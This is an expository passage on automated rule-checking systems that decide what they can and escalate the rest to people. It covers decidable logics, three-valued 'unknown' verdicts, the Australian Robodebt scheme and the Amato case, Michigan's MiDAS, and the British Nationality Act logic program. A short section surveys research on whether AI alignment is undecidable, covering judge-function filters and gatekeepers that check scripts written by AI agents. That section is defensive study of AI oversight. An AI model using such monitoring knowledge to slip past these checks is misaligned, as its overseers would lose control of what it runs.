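# Rule-checking systems that decide what they can and refer the rest to people

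## What a rule checker can decide and what it has to hand over

A norm is a statement that requires, forbids or permits something. Norms come from statutes, company policies, professional codes and ethical theories, and large organisations have more of them than their staff can apply by hand. Researchers and firms have therefore written norm checkers, programs that check facts against norms and report whether they comply. For example, a checker may report that a loan application meets the lending rules, or that disclosing a customer's file broke the privacy policy.

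Some norms suit automated checking much better than others. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026), a paper on whether language models can tell which norms are suitable, gives an example from each extreme. A few lines of code can check whether a firm retains its logs for twenty-four months, but no program can settle whether a disclosure is adequate. A checker that must return yes or no to both questions has no basis for its answer to the second.

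One family of designs avoids this. The checker records where each norm came from, answers only the questions that a program can settle, and passes every other case to a named person or another outside source of judgement. Passing on a case, or the unsettled part of one, is called escalation. Such a design depends on knowing which questions a program can settle, and mathematics can only partly establish that.

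### Decidable questions

A class of yes-or-no questions is decidable if some algorithm halts with the right answer on every question in the class, however long it takes. If no single algorithm does this, the class is undecidable. Any one question is trivially decidable on its own, because either a program that prints "yes" or a program that prints "no" answers it correctly.

First-order logic uses "every", "some", "and", "or" and "not" to make statements about individuals and the relations between them. Many written rules can be expressed in it. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no algorithm can decide, for every first-order sentence, whether it holds in all possible circumstances. A program can list all proofs, so if a sentence does hold in all circumstances, the program will eventually find its proof. If the sentence does not, the search may run forever, and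 there is no general way to tell such a search from one that will eventually succeed.

Languages that give up some expressive power get their algorithm back. These are decidable fragments, and each has its price:

- Propositional logic joins whole statements with "and", "or" and "not". A program can try every combination of true and false, so it always finishes, but "every employee" needs a separate statement for each employee.
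- Datalog, a rule language for databases, has variables and lets rules feed into one another. It has no means of constructing new objects, so finitely many names yield finitely many conclusions and the derivation runs dry.
- Description logics classify things and relate them in pairs. Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014), in *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, translate the standard logic of "ought" and "may" into one of them and give the result to a theorem prover that always reaches an answer. The clauses they use relate at most two things at a time, so "the bank sent the file to the broker" needs a detour.
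- Linear arithmetic covers sums, thresholds and deadlines. Allow it to multiply two unknown whole numbers and decidability goes.

If the record of a case is finite and complete, a program can check it against any first-order rule by working through the entries, much as a database answers a query. The theorem of 1936 applies to questions about all possible records, such as whether two rules could ever clash or whether a company policy guarantees compliance with a statute. A designer who wants only verdicts on cases can therefore use a more expressive rule language than a designer who also wants to prove things about the rulebook.

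Some researchers do not restrict their logic to keep it decidable. In *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019) use higher-order logic, which is undecidable, because they think obligation and permission behave too intricately for the efficient formalisms. They report that undecidability often did not hinder experiments in their case studies, and that a decidable problem can stay decidable after translation into the larger language. Their approach seems right for research, where someone can stop a search that runs too long. A checker that must approve a payment before a clerk can make it needs at least a time limit, and it should report that it has not reached an answer if time runs out.

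### Five reasons for having no answer

Formal undecidability is the most famous reason a checker might return no answer, but it is probably the rarest in everyday compliance work. More computing power does not solve it, and neither does more data, because the checker may already have every relevant fact. Changing the question helps, either by stating it in a more restricted language or by adding a time limit. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, works out how much computation a time-limited question requires of a gatekeeper that admits or refuses programs. Every question about a program's first T steps is decidable, since the gatekeeper can run the program for T steps and observe what happens. But a gatekeeper that is always right must use roughly T steps of computation on some programs, however cleverly it analyzes their code.

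That turns the problem into the second kind, one that takes too much computation. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, illustrates this with a salad bar. If ingredients can spoil one another, the only sure way to find the best salad is to consider every combination, and 30 ingredients make 1,073,741,823 of them. At one salad a second, that takes about 34 years. Faster computing helps up to a point. At a billion salads a second, 30 ingredients take one second, 50 take 13 days, and 60 take about 37 years. (Stenseke prints 37 billion years for 60 ingredients, which is the figure at one salad a second.) Each further ingredient doubles the work, so past some size the solution is to settle for a good answer instead of the best one.

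Missing facts are a more ordinary problem, which can be solved by checking a payslip, making a phone call or looking in the register. The danger is that the program may use a default in the meantime, as happened in *Robodebt*, an Australian welfare scheme. *Code-as-Auditor* (2026), a system that turns regulations into executable code, treats a missing fact as unavailable evidence and can mark the point as unresolved.

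Even a complete file leaves open whether a judgement term applies. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into the public park, which Caputo (2024) retells with its later complications in *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning*. The rule excludes cars, but bicycles, roller skates and prams are harder cases, as are an ambulance on its way to a heart attack and a military truck that the town wants to mount as a memorial. Someone may know the truck's weight, history and engine condition and still not know whether it is a "vehicle" here. Hart called this the open texture of language: a word has a settled core of meaning and a penumbra where somebody has to exercise discretion. Definitions narrow the penumbra a little, but their own terms then need defining.

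As *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) explains, lawmakers often use words such as "reasonable", "fair" or "unconscionable" to leave discretion to the courts. A programmer who codes "within a reasonable time" as "within ten days" has therefore made a decision that the legislature left to the courts. This is over-claiming, which means treating a judgement term as if a program could check it. Only someone with authority can settle such a term, but their decision can also guide later cases. On Caputo's account of Hart, precedents accumulate and map out the meaning of the phrase. Once a court has ruled that tricycles may enter the park, a checker can store the ruling and apply it to the next tricycle without referring the case to a person.

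The fifth reason is that two clear norms can conflict. For example, one may require a firm to keep a customer's records for seven years while another requires it to erase them on request. If the legal system ranks the two, such as by putting the later statute over the earlier or the special rule over the general one, the checker can apply that ranking. Otherwise, someone entitled to rank them has to do so. The same is true when an ethical code leaves two values unordered.

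Programs are good at finding conflicts but poor at identifying what caused them. Furbach and colleagues translate the same English sentences into logic in three ways, using a standard puzzle of four statements: a person ought not to steal; he steals; if he steals he ought to be punished; if he does not steal he ought not to be punished. In the first translation, the prover finds a contradiction. In the second, the statements are consistent, but the duty to punish follows from the ban on stealing, which nobody intended. The third is also consistent and gives the sensible result that the thief ought to be punished. So when a checker reports a conflict, a person has to determine whether the norms themselves conflict or the translation is wrong.

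### Turing's oracle and the human one

The usual name for an outside source of answers is an oracle, a word that comes from a paper Turing published in 1939. He imagined a machine that could put certain questions to an oracle and receive the right answer in a single step. He left the oracle's nature open, except that it could not be a machine. The purpose was to compare the difficulty of undecidable problems by asking which others could be solved given the answers to one. Pérez-Acle uses oracles in the same way. An oracle for the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops on a given input, would be enough to decide whether a program will ever perform a forbidden operation. To decide whether a program leaks a secret or answers every request, the gatekeeper needs a second oracle, one for the halting problem of machines that already have the first.

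In compliance systems the oracle is an official, a court, a register or, in some designs, a language model. The program takes the answer as given, as Turing's machine did, but the assumptions that justified this don't hold for human oracles. Officials make mistakes, two of them may disagree about the same file, and an answer can take weeks. Sileno, Boer and van Engers (2018), in *The Role of Normware in Trustworthy and Explainable AI*, find that machine learning still assumes the oracle is right, since training corrects a model against the oracle's answers. They propose a second-order oracle that selects among the first-order ones. Courts of appeal do something similar for judges, and a checker that relies on people needs an equivalent, as well as a deadline for answers.

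The human oracle, however, is accountable. An official acts under a mandate, answers to a superior and signs the decision, whereas Turing's oracle did not have to give reasons. For judgement terms, another difference seems to matter more than speed or error. Turing's oracle reports an answer that was already fixed, while a court that rules on the memorial truck partly makes the answer. The court's office gives it the authority to do this, so a system that predicted the ruling, however accurately, would not have decided the case.

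If a checker escalates a formally undecidable case to a person, the organisation gets someone who takes responsibility for a risk, which may be worth having. It should not expect a better proof, because nobody has shown that a human can decide the halting problem.

### The design in five parts

The first part, the norm base, holds each norm in a form the checker can run, along with its provenance, meaning the text, authority and version it came from. In *The Alignment Flywheel* (2026), each norm has an identifier, a kind, a specification, a severity, a weight and a description. The kind determines whether the checker searches for banned keywords, matches a text pattern, compares several fields or applies a threshold. There is no field for the source text or its version. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) offers something close to this provenance record, since it proposes recording every amendment,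 commencement and overruling decision as an event. With such a record, an auditor can test an old verdict against the law in force at the time. When a court overturns a reading, the auditor can also find the old verdicts that relied on it.

Facts make up the second part. They need provenance too, and they need a way to be absent.

The third part, the checker, combines the two and returns its verdict along with the norms it used. Benzmüller and colleagues place it between planning and action. An AI planner suggests an action, and a separate reasoner assesses it against explicit legal and ethical theories and explains the result. The system does not execute the action until the assessment is complete.

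A router comes fourth, and it uses the five reasons to decide where each unsettled case goes. A missing payslip should go to the applicant or the employer, a question of reasonableness to an officer with the power to answer it, a conflict of norms to whoever can rank or amend them, and a timeout to an engineer. If every unsettled case goes to one inbox, the clerk has to work out the reason again. The checker can help by reporting more than "unknown", because different gaps require different people to do different things. *A Four-Valued Normative Intermediate Representation for ASP-Oriented Compliance Reasoning* (Yang, Wu and Ji, 2026) describes a rule format for checking technical standards in which a rule's status is "pending" if nothing shows whether it applies, "contested" if the evidence on that point conflicts, and "unknown" if it applies but nothing shows whether anyone has complied.

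The last part is a named recipient with a log of the question, the facts the recipient saw, the answer, the reasons and the date. The answer returns to the system as a fact about this case or, if the recipient has authority to make rules, as a new norm with its own provenance. The designer has to choose in advance what happens if nobody answers. The system can fail closed, which means it refuses or refers the unsettled case, or fail open, which means it lets the case through.

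### "Not proved" and "unknown"

Prolog and related logic programming languages treat a statement as false if they can't prove it. This convention, called negation as failure, works well for a railway timetable, which lists every train, but poorly for a case file, which is seldom complete.

The direction of the error depends on how the norm is worded. Under "disclose only if the customer has consented", the checker treats an empty field as no consent and blocks the disclosure. Under "disclose unless the customer has objected", it treats an empty field as no objection and allows the disclosure. Both results are silent defaults, meaning yes-or-no verdicts on an unsettled case that give no sign it was unsettled.

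The alternative is a third value. The usual tables go back to the logician Stephen Kleene, who introduced them in 1938.

| and | true | unknown | false |
|---|---|---|---|
| **true** | true | unknown | false |
| **unknown** | unknown | unknown | false |
| **false** | false | false | false |

| or | true | unknown | false |
|---|---|---|---|
| **true** | true | true | true |
| **unknown** | true | unknown | unknown |
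| **false** | true | unknown | false |

To fill in a cell, you replace each "unknown" first with true and then with false. If the result is the same every time, that result goes in the cell. Otherwise the cell is "unknown".

Suppose a bank may disclose an account history if the customer has consented or a court has ordered it. If the signed consent is on file and nobody has checked for a court order, the condition is "true or unknown", which is true, so the bank may disclose and there is nothing to escalate. If the customer has refused in writing and the court order is again unchecked, the condition is "false or unknown", which is unknown, so the router sends the legal desk one question, whether there is an order. Negation as failure gives the same result as the table in the first case, but in the second it returns "forbidden", and the bank unknowingly disobeys the court order if there is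 one.

A more realistic version of the rule adds a second condition, that the disclosure be no wider than is reasonable for its purpose. "Reasonable" is a judgement term, so the checker enters "unknown" for this condition until a person decides it. If the customer has consented, the result is now "true and unknown", which is unknown, and a person has to look. That person only has to decide whether the disclosure is reasonable, because that question is the residual (what remains of the norm once the available facts have been applied). A norm with a judgement term does not require human review in every case. If the customer has refused and the legal desk confirms that there is no order, the first condition is false, so the whole rule is false, and the bank refuses without asking anyone what is reasonable.

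Kleene's tables refer cases to people somewhat too often. If a customer's residence is unknown, "resident or not resident" becomes "unknown or unknown", which the tables evaluate as unknown, although the statement is true either way. A rule that permits a disclosure to residents under one clause and to non-residents under another would therefore send the case to a person needlessly. A checker could instead try every way of filling the gaps to see whether the verdict changes, but the number of ways doubles with each missing yes-or-no fact. Yang and colleagues prove a similar gap in difficulty for their own format. Evaluating fixed evidence takes polynomial time, while representative queries about possible completions of the evidence are as hard as the hardest problems in the classes NP and coNP, for which nobody knows a fast method.

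Their format also has a fourth value, "conflicting". The format stores support for a fact separately from support against it, so it can distinguish a disagreement between two inspectors from a lack of evidence. An obligation can then come out as both fulfilled and violated, and a separate policy determines how to report that. Without the fourth value, their definitions of "and" and "at least one of these two" are the same as the tables above.

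### The argument that machine ethics is impossible

All of this would have little point if computability theory ruled out moral machines. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, come closest to showing that it does. They use four trolley problems to challenge the promise that engineers could program the laws of war into autonomous weapons. In the first, every option harms someone. In the second, the outcome depends on whether a saboteur changes her mind. In the third, the agent does not know that rust has jammed the switch. These three problems involve conflict or missing facts, and Englert and colleagues grant that a human would do no better.

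The fourth case is new. The saboteur, apparently reformed, delivers control software for the railway switch, along with its source code. A robot guard must release her if the software never steers a train at the workers, and must hold her otherwise. Every fact is available, and there is exactly one right choice.

No guard program can correctly judge, for all control software, whether some input will make it turn the switch towards the workers. The proof uses the halting problem, which Turing had proved undecidable. For any program B with an input y, we can write control software A that, on receiving an input of length n, simulates B on y for n steps. If B stops within those steps, A issues the command that turns the switch towards the workers. Otherwise, A finishes without issuing it. A always finishes fast, but there is an input that makes it issue the command if and only if B eventually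 stops on y. A guard that judged all such software correctly would therefore solve the halting problem.

Rice's theorem (1953) generalises the result. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given property, if the property concerns what programs compute and some programs have it while others don't. Englert and colleagues do not use the theorem, but Melo, Máximo and colleagues do in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), concluding that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI always satisfies a given standard for its outputs. *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) applies the halting problem to moral reasoning itself, arguing that a machine cannot determine in advance whether it will find a solution or search for ever.

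This last version does not apply to a checker that works in a decidable fragment, since such a checker halts by construction. The proof about the guard is sound, but it shows only that no algorithm is right about all programs, not that machine ethics is impossible. Englert and colleagues acknowledge that an algorithm may be right about some programs, and that the bad cases might be rare and contrived. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) points out that Rice's theorem likewise leaves open whether a machine can settle the matter for any particular function.

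Melo and colleagues accept that the theorem holds for arbitrary programs, but reply that nobody has to accept arbitrary programs. Engineers can build a system from parts proven to have the property in question, using only operations that preserve it. If a system always halts and its inputs are L bits long, the property is decidable in principle, because a tester could try all 2^L inputs, but this is infeasible in practice. Engineers can also leave the system unchanged and run a judge function on each output, substituting a harmless output whenever the judge function rejects one. The design with a norm checker is close to this filter, but can also escalate. Melo and colleagues identify a weakness that applies here too, since the guarantee no longer holds when the model runs in a loop as an agent, unless something caps the number of rounds.

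Pérez-Acle makes the reply more exact. A gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that contains every program it must admit and none it must refuse, not a verdict on every program. Operating systems already use such a list. The eBPF verifier admits the kernel extensions it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some that are safe. This approach can reject many permitted programs. In an exhaustive test on tiny model programs, the simplest such list for safety never admitted a forbidden program, but the share of permitted programs it admitted fell from 71.9% to 47.3% as the programs grew from three states to five.

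How much the undecidable cases matter depends a good deal on who submits the programs. Pérez-Acle found that about 1.6% of 2.2 million random programs were unsafe, and a trial run of 128 steps caught every program known to be unsafe. But every shortcut failed against programs written to defeat the gatekeeper. The choice of norm also matters. A finite record of a program's behaviour can confirm that it published a signed attestation before acting, but not that it will never leak.

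The dispute doesn't affect the bank's disclosure rule, because the checker there receives a file, a recipient, a date and a consent form, and doesn't have to judge a program. The theorem applies in full when an AI agent writes scripts and requests permission to run them. The gate then has to restrict what the agent may write, demand a proof, or run the script in a guarded environment. Englert and colleagues similarly recommend requiring manufacturers to supply a computer-checkable proof with the software. Checking a proof is decidable even where finding one is not. They also want tamper-proof logs and a registered legal custodian for every autonomous robot, who would in effect be the named recipient for referred cases.

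Melo and colleagues concede that the main practical difficulty with their filter is defining the judge function. For the bank's rule, that means defining "reasonable", which would still be difficult if the halting problem were decidable.

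## Robodebt, where a default replaced missing facts

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme, run from 2015 to 2019, in which the Australian government demanded repayment of welfare it believed it had overpaid. The main rule it applied contains no term as vague as "reasonable". Under the Social Security Act 1991, a person's benefit for a fortnight depends on their income in that fortnight, so a program with the fortnightly figures can calculate the entitlement. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits through its Centrelink service, often had no confirmed fortnightly figures for past years, so it produced them by division.

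### One annual figure, 26 fortnightly ones

The department had two records of a person's earnings. The person had declared income each fortnight while drawing the benefit, and the Australian Taxation Office held the total that each employer reported paying. Employers also reported a period of employment, but they could simply give the whole financial year. According to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reprints the overview of the official inquiry, if the records disagreed and the person did not explain why, the department spread the employer's total evenly over the fortnights in the reported period. It treated the result as the person's income for each fortnight, recalculated the benefit and claimed the difference.

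In a simplified example, a benefit pays $500 a fortnight (all Robodebt amounts here are in Australian dollars) and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100. Someone works for the first 13 fortnights of the year at $2,000 a fortnight, loses the job, and draws the benefit for the remaining 13. They truthfully declare no income while on the benefit and receive $6,500 in all. The employer reports paying them $26,000 for the year.

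| In each fortnight on benefit | Actual | After averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $0 | $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 |
| Entitlement | $500 | $500 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $50 |
| Overpayment | $0 | $450 |
| **Debt over 13 fortnights** | **$0** | **$5,850** |

With the scheme's 10 per cent penalty, the demand comes to $6,435, which is nearly everything the person received while out of work.

An annual total can sometimes prove that a debt exists, but not in this example. The debt could be anything from nothing, if all the pay fell in the working half of the year, to the full $6,500, if at least $1,100 fell in every fortnight on benefit, so the right verdict is "unknown". Suppose that someone else drew the benefit all year and declared nothing, while an employer paid them the same $26,000. However the employer timed the payments, this person received at least $500 too much and at most $11,800.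 A program can therefore prove that this person has a debt, but not how large it is. Averaging produces one exact figure for each person, which hides the difference between the two cases.

The method is accurate for people who earn a steady income all year, but many people on benefits don't. Peter Whiteford, an academic who analysed the scheme for the inquiry, makes this point in Austaxpolicy and singles out students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. In the ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, he recalls thinking "they can't possibly have done that" when he noticed the flaw in 2017.

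### What the department removed

For years before Robodebt, the department matched its records against tax data and treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Each year, staff picked the files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment, about 20,000 in all. A compliance officer read each file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not explain the mismatch, required the employer to give more specific pay information. Robodebt was meant to deal with 866,857 mismatches from three financial years, mostly online and with as little staff involvement as possible. The department left the compliance division's telephone number out of its letters so that people would have to use the website.

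Robodebt also reversed the burden of proof. Recipients had to show what they had earned up to five years earlier, although the department's own website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Some of their employers had closed. The department had legal powers to get the information from employers, but it left recipients, who had no such powers, to get it themselves.

In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of recipients made contact, so the department could expect averaging to become the usual outcome once it automated the process. It wrote to former recipients at whatever address it still held, and people who had moved, misunderstood the letter or thought their dealings with Centrelink were over ended up with averaged debts. By 27 January 2017, according to departmental figures in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 99,404 people had averaged debts, 76 per cent of those who had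 gone through the online version.

Replying did not always help. Some people logged on and confirmed the employer's name and their annual income, which were correct. Nobody warned them that the department would then average that income over a period that was often the entire year. The department treated their answer as confirmation of their income in each fortnight.

The debt notices did not explain the calculation, so recipients couldn't tell that the department had estimated their income. Before Robodebt, staff used averages only in limited circumstances, often after the recipient agreed that the average matched what they had earned. Robodebt used averages without this evidence of actual earnings.

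### A debt of $2,924.28 that was really $1.48

Deanna Amato worked for a café and began full-time study in February 2012. She then received Austudy, a benefit for older students, and declared her café wages for each fortnight. The Australian Government Solicitor's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019), filed in her court case, describes what happened when the department reviewed those payments years later.

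The tax data showed income of $24,811 for the year to June 2012. The department divided this by 366 days and multiplied by 14, which gave $949.05 a fortnight. It replaced every amount she had declared with that figure and calculated a debt of $2,924.28, plus a penalty of $291.10. The debt was larger than the $2,882.20 she had received in the period, because the calculation included a fortnight for which the department had not paid her.

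People handled this case, despite the name Robodebt. The department had changed the scheme in 2017 so that a compliance officer reviewed the file when a recipient did not respond. Amato's officer checked the department's records, telephoned twice and left messages. Fifty-three minutes after the second unanswered call, the officer decided that she owed the money. Under the manual, officers could use a person's reported income only if they could verify it in conversation with that person. The officer could therefore see the best available evidence of Amato's income in each fortnight but had to use an average instead.

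Amato knew nothing about this because the letters went to an address she had left in 2014, and one of them came back. In September 2018 the government took her entire tax refund of $1,709.87. Ten days later she updated her address online, but the department did not send the letters again, and she learned of the debt from her accountant in January 2019. When she telephoned, another officer checked the calculation, corrected the starting date and reduced the debt to $2,504.42, but kept the averaging.

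In June 2019 she sued. The following month the department finally used its powers to ask her employer and her bank for records. The employer's information, which had been available all along and could settle the question, arrived within seven days. It showed that the department had overpaid her by $1.48 in one fortnight and underpaid her by $3.81 in another. The department had also owed her $482.83 for the fortnight it had wrongly counted as paid. It waived the $1.48.

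The government conceded shortly before the hearing, The Canberra Times reported, and on 27 November 2019 the Federal Court made orders that both sides had agreed to. Information Age's *Court finds robodebt unlawful* quotes the orders' central statement, that the conclusion that a debt had arisen was "irrational, in the requisite legal sense". The orders concerned only Amato's debt, and the judge did not have to decide a contested argument, although news reports often describe the outcome as a ruling against the whole scheme. Still, every debt that rested on averaging alone had the same defect.

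### The government's reasons and the Commission's answers

The government presented the scheme in its 2015 budget as a way to prevent fraud, recover debts and assess payments better. It expected the whole package to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly from the income matching that became Robodebt. Recovering real overpayments is a legitimate aim, and no department can investigate hundreds of thousands of files as thoroughly as it can 20,000. But the Royal Commission that investigated the scheme in 2022 and 2023 said that a mismatch does not necessarily indicate an overpayment. It also thought that the files already reviewed each year had probably yielded most of the money, because staff had picked the most promising ones. If so, the department had based its estimate of savings from the remaining files on its best cases.

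Ministers also said that nothing had really changed, because the department had always used averaging. The Commission called this false, because staff had never before applied averages automatically to everyone who failed to supply better information. Scott Morrison, who took the proposal to Cabinet as social services minister and later became prime minister, still defends part of the claim. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, argues that a later investigation supports his evidence that averaging was a longstanding practice. He may be right, but that doesn't show that the department could lawfully use averages as its only proof of a debt.

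In 2017, an in-house lawyer at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, defended averaging as a last resort for people who had been given the chance to respond and had not. The Commission noted that the lawyer's opinion cited no legislation or case law, and that lawyers in the same department had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the Act. Amato's case also makes the "last resort" claim hard to accept. Victoria Legal Aid's *Written Submissions of the Applicant* (2019), which argued her side, points out that the department had ample powers to obtain accurate information and used them only after she sued.

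### The cost

Published totals differ because some count what the government demanded and others count what it recovered. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that the government raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. It recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). The harm went beyond money. Some people first heard of a debt from a debt collector, families received demands at Christmas, and by early 2017 the press had reported a young man's suicide.

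A class action followed on behalf of about 648,000 people. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes the settlement, under which the government paid $112 million including legal costs and agreed not to pursue invalid debts. News reports often put the settlement at $1.2 billion, a figure that also includes refunds and cancelled debts. In September 2025, after the Royal Commission had uncovered new evidence, the government agreed to pay a further $475 million in compensation, subject to the court's approval.

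In 2024 the Public Service Commissioner found that twelve current and former public servants had breached their code of conduct 97 times between them, according to The Conversation's *Two former federal departmental heads breached public service code 25 times*. One of the two former heads of the human services department had caused averaging to resume in August 2017, when she knew or ought to have known that the debts might be inaccurate. The Commissioner also noted that front-line and junior staff had raised concerns properly but nobody had listened.

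In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission reported on six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. Its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* finds that two of them engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell intentionally misled social services department officials in 2015 while they were preparing the Cabinet submission, and Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The investigators cleared the other four, including Morrison. They did not refer anyone for prosecution because they lacked enough admissible evidence to prove an offence.

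### Michigan's automated fraud findings

The US state of Michigan had already made a similar mistake with unemployment benefits. Its Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013, and until August 2015 the system could find claimants guilty of fraud without staff examining the case. When an employer's records disagreed with a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. If the claimant did not answer within ten days, MiDAS could find them guilty of fraud, with a penalty of up to four times the money at issue. Claimants who later sued alleged that it also spread a quarter's earnings evenly over the weeks, much as Robodebt did with a year's earnings.

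The agency first reviewed 22,427 of the fully automated fraud findings and concluded that 93 per cent were wrong. A wider review in 2017 found error rates of 85 per cent for 40,195 automated findings and 44 per cent for another 22,589 in which staff had played some part. The lower rate suggests that staff caught some errors, but they still missed many, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

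Fraud also depends on what a person knew, which wage records cannot show, so the automatic findings of fraud involved over-claiming as well as guessing at missing earnings. Robodebt's penalty had a similar defect. The Act allowed a penalty if a person had failed to provide information the law required, or had "knowingly or recklessly" given false information. The department charged Amato a penalty because she had not answered letters that never reached her.

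### How much an "unknown" verdict would have prevented

A checker that could return "unknown" would not have calculated a debt for the worker in the example above. It would also have kept a confirmed annual total separate from a confirmed fortnightly one, and a missing reply separate from an admission. Robodebt's silent default directly caused these errors. Such a checker would also have caused problems for the budget, because at the old rate of 20,000 reviews a year, staff would have needed about 43 years to review 866,857 mismatches. A pilot that counted its unknowns could have shown, before the national rollout, that much of the predicted saving depended on deciding cases without the facts.

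However, Amato would have faced the same demand even if the program had reported "unknown" to the officers. Her file recorded that the income figures came from averaged tax data, so the officers knew they were working with an estimate. Under the manual, they had to treat this estimate as accurate enough to establish a debt if they could not reach her or she could not explain the difference. The fault was an unlawful policy about what to do with unsettled cases, and the social services department had advised before the scheme began that averaging would need a change in the law. Parliament could in theory have made entitlement depend on average income. The arithmetic would then have been right, but people who had received the correct benefit under the old rule would retrospectively have become debtors.

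Other failures were ordinary bad management. The department launched the online system nationally without properly evaluating the pilots or testing the screens on users. When the system failed to match two versions of an employer's name, it sometimes counted the same earnings twice. An "unknown" verdict would not prevent that kind of error, because the checker has a figure and no sign that it is wrong. Officials also misled the Ombudsman, which no verdict would have prevented.

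The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, which address the policy and its management more directly than they address the default. The Commission recommended that budget proposals state whether they need a change in the law and include any legal advice about it. For automated decisions, it recommended a clear route to review, a plain-language explanation on departmental websites, published business rules and algorithms, and a body with power to audit the systems. Publishing the rules would probably have exposed the flaw in the averaging quickly, since anyone who has worked irregular hours can see it. A right to review does less for someone like Amato, who lost her refund months before she knew there was anything to review. None of the recommendations would require a system to mark a debt as unproven when the records cannot establish it.

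In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, legal scholar Terry Carney argues that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes. The general legal framework that the Commission proposed is also still missing. The Australian government finished consulting on one in January 2025 but has set no date for a draft, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Tin Tức in *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*. In September 2026 Kate Chaney, a member of parliament, introduced her own bill to require notice, an explanation and a right to request review. The same article reports a warning from the Centre for Public Integrity, an independent research body, that the tool that now sets the level of home care for older Australians often underestimates what people need, and that assessors are not allowed to correct the result.

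## Statutes written as logic programs, from British nationality to Madrid school admissions

Unlike Robodebt, which estimated the facts it lacked, a program written three decades earlier prompted its user for them. In July and August 1983 Fariba Sadri, a student at Imperial College London, translated most of the British Nationality Act 1981 into logic without help from a lawyer. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes the result, which has about 500 rules and covers some 50 of the Act's 73 pages.

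The group chose this Act because it was new, fairly self-contained and still free of case law. They never meant to build a working service. By December 1983 the roughly 150 rules on acquiring citizenship ran on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory. The next month the group demonstrated the program to Home Office officials who had helped to draft the Act.

### How a section becomes a rule

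Under section 1(1), a person born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect is a British citizen if, at the time of the birth, either parent was a British citizen or settled in the country. The program needs one rule for each alternative. Slightly simplified, the first is:

```
X acquires citizenship on date D under section 1(1) if
    X was born in the UK on D,
    D is 1 January 1983 or later,
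    P is a parent of X,
    P was a British citizen on D.
```

The program works backwards from the conclusion. To find out whether Peter is a citizen, it looks for a rule that would make him one, then tries to establish each of the rule's conditions using another rule, a stored fact, a calculation or a question to the user. In the published example, the user answers that Peter was born in the UK on 3 May 1983 and that William is his father, and the program then prompts the user for information about William. The user can type "why" at any question to see the chain of rules that led to it, and "how" after the verdict to see the derivation.

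Each verdict names the section that confers citizenship, which is a basic form of provenance. Sadri's first version did not record the section, but this became necessary because section 1(3) applies only to people who are not citizens under 1(1) or 1(2). Other sections forced larger changes. Section 47, for example, lets a child become legitimate when the parents later marry, so the child can gain a legal father years after birth. "Parent of" therefore had to become "parent of, on a given date" in every rule that mentioned parents.

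### Questions that the user may not be able to answer

The user can answer most of the program's questions from the family papers. But before the program confirms Peter's citizenship, the user must also state whether William had the right of abode under the Immigration Act 1971. That is a legal question about another statute, and Sergot and colleagues expected a human expert or a second program to answer it. The program accepts the user's answer without checking it, so a clerk's "yes" has the same effect as an immigration lawyer's.

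The Act also uses terms that require judgement, such as "good character" and "sufficient knowledge of English", without defining them. The program assumes that such a term applies and includes the assumption in its answer, for example that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. In effect, this leaves the undecided question to the user, without identifying who has the authority to judge Peter's character.

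Ministerial discretion gets similar treatment. Section 3(4) allows the Secretary of State, in special circumstances, to treat a reference to twelve months as a reference to six years. Sadri wrote one rule for the ordinary period and another that applies only if the Secretary of State has decided to extend it. The minister's decision enters the program as a fact, which seems right, since a program could not work it out from the Act. Kowalski's *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation* quotes section 44(2), which relieves the Secretary of State of any duty to give reasons for discretionary decisions under the Act, so a log's space for reasons could lawfully be left blank.

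*JusticeBot* (Westermann and Benyekhlef, 2023) gives users more help with judgement terms. Thousands of people have used the tool, which explains housing law in Quebec. A landlord there may be able to end a lease if the tenant is "frequently late" with the rent, a phrase the legislation does not define. Landlords using the tool answer for themselves whether the phrase applies, with summaries of earlier rulings to guide them. One judge held that seven late payments in twelve months were frequent, but in another case two in three months were not. This works for someone exploring their rights, because a tribunal will decide any dispute afterwards. If an agency used the landlord's answer to end the lease, the landlord would be deciding their own case.

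### The abandoned infant

Section 1(2) deals with newborn babies found abandoned in the UK. The law treats them as born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". For most exceptions in the Act, negation as failure (treating what the program cannot prove as false) gives the right result, because the general rule should stand if nobody shows that an exception applies. In this section it can reverse the law. Suppose nobody knows who the parents are:

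1. The program looks for a parent who was a citizen or settled in the UK, and finds none.
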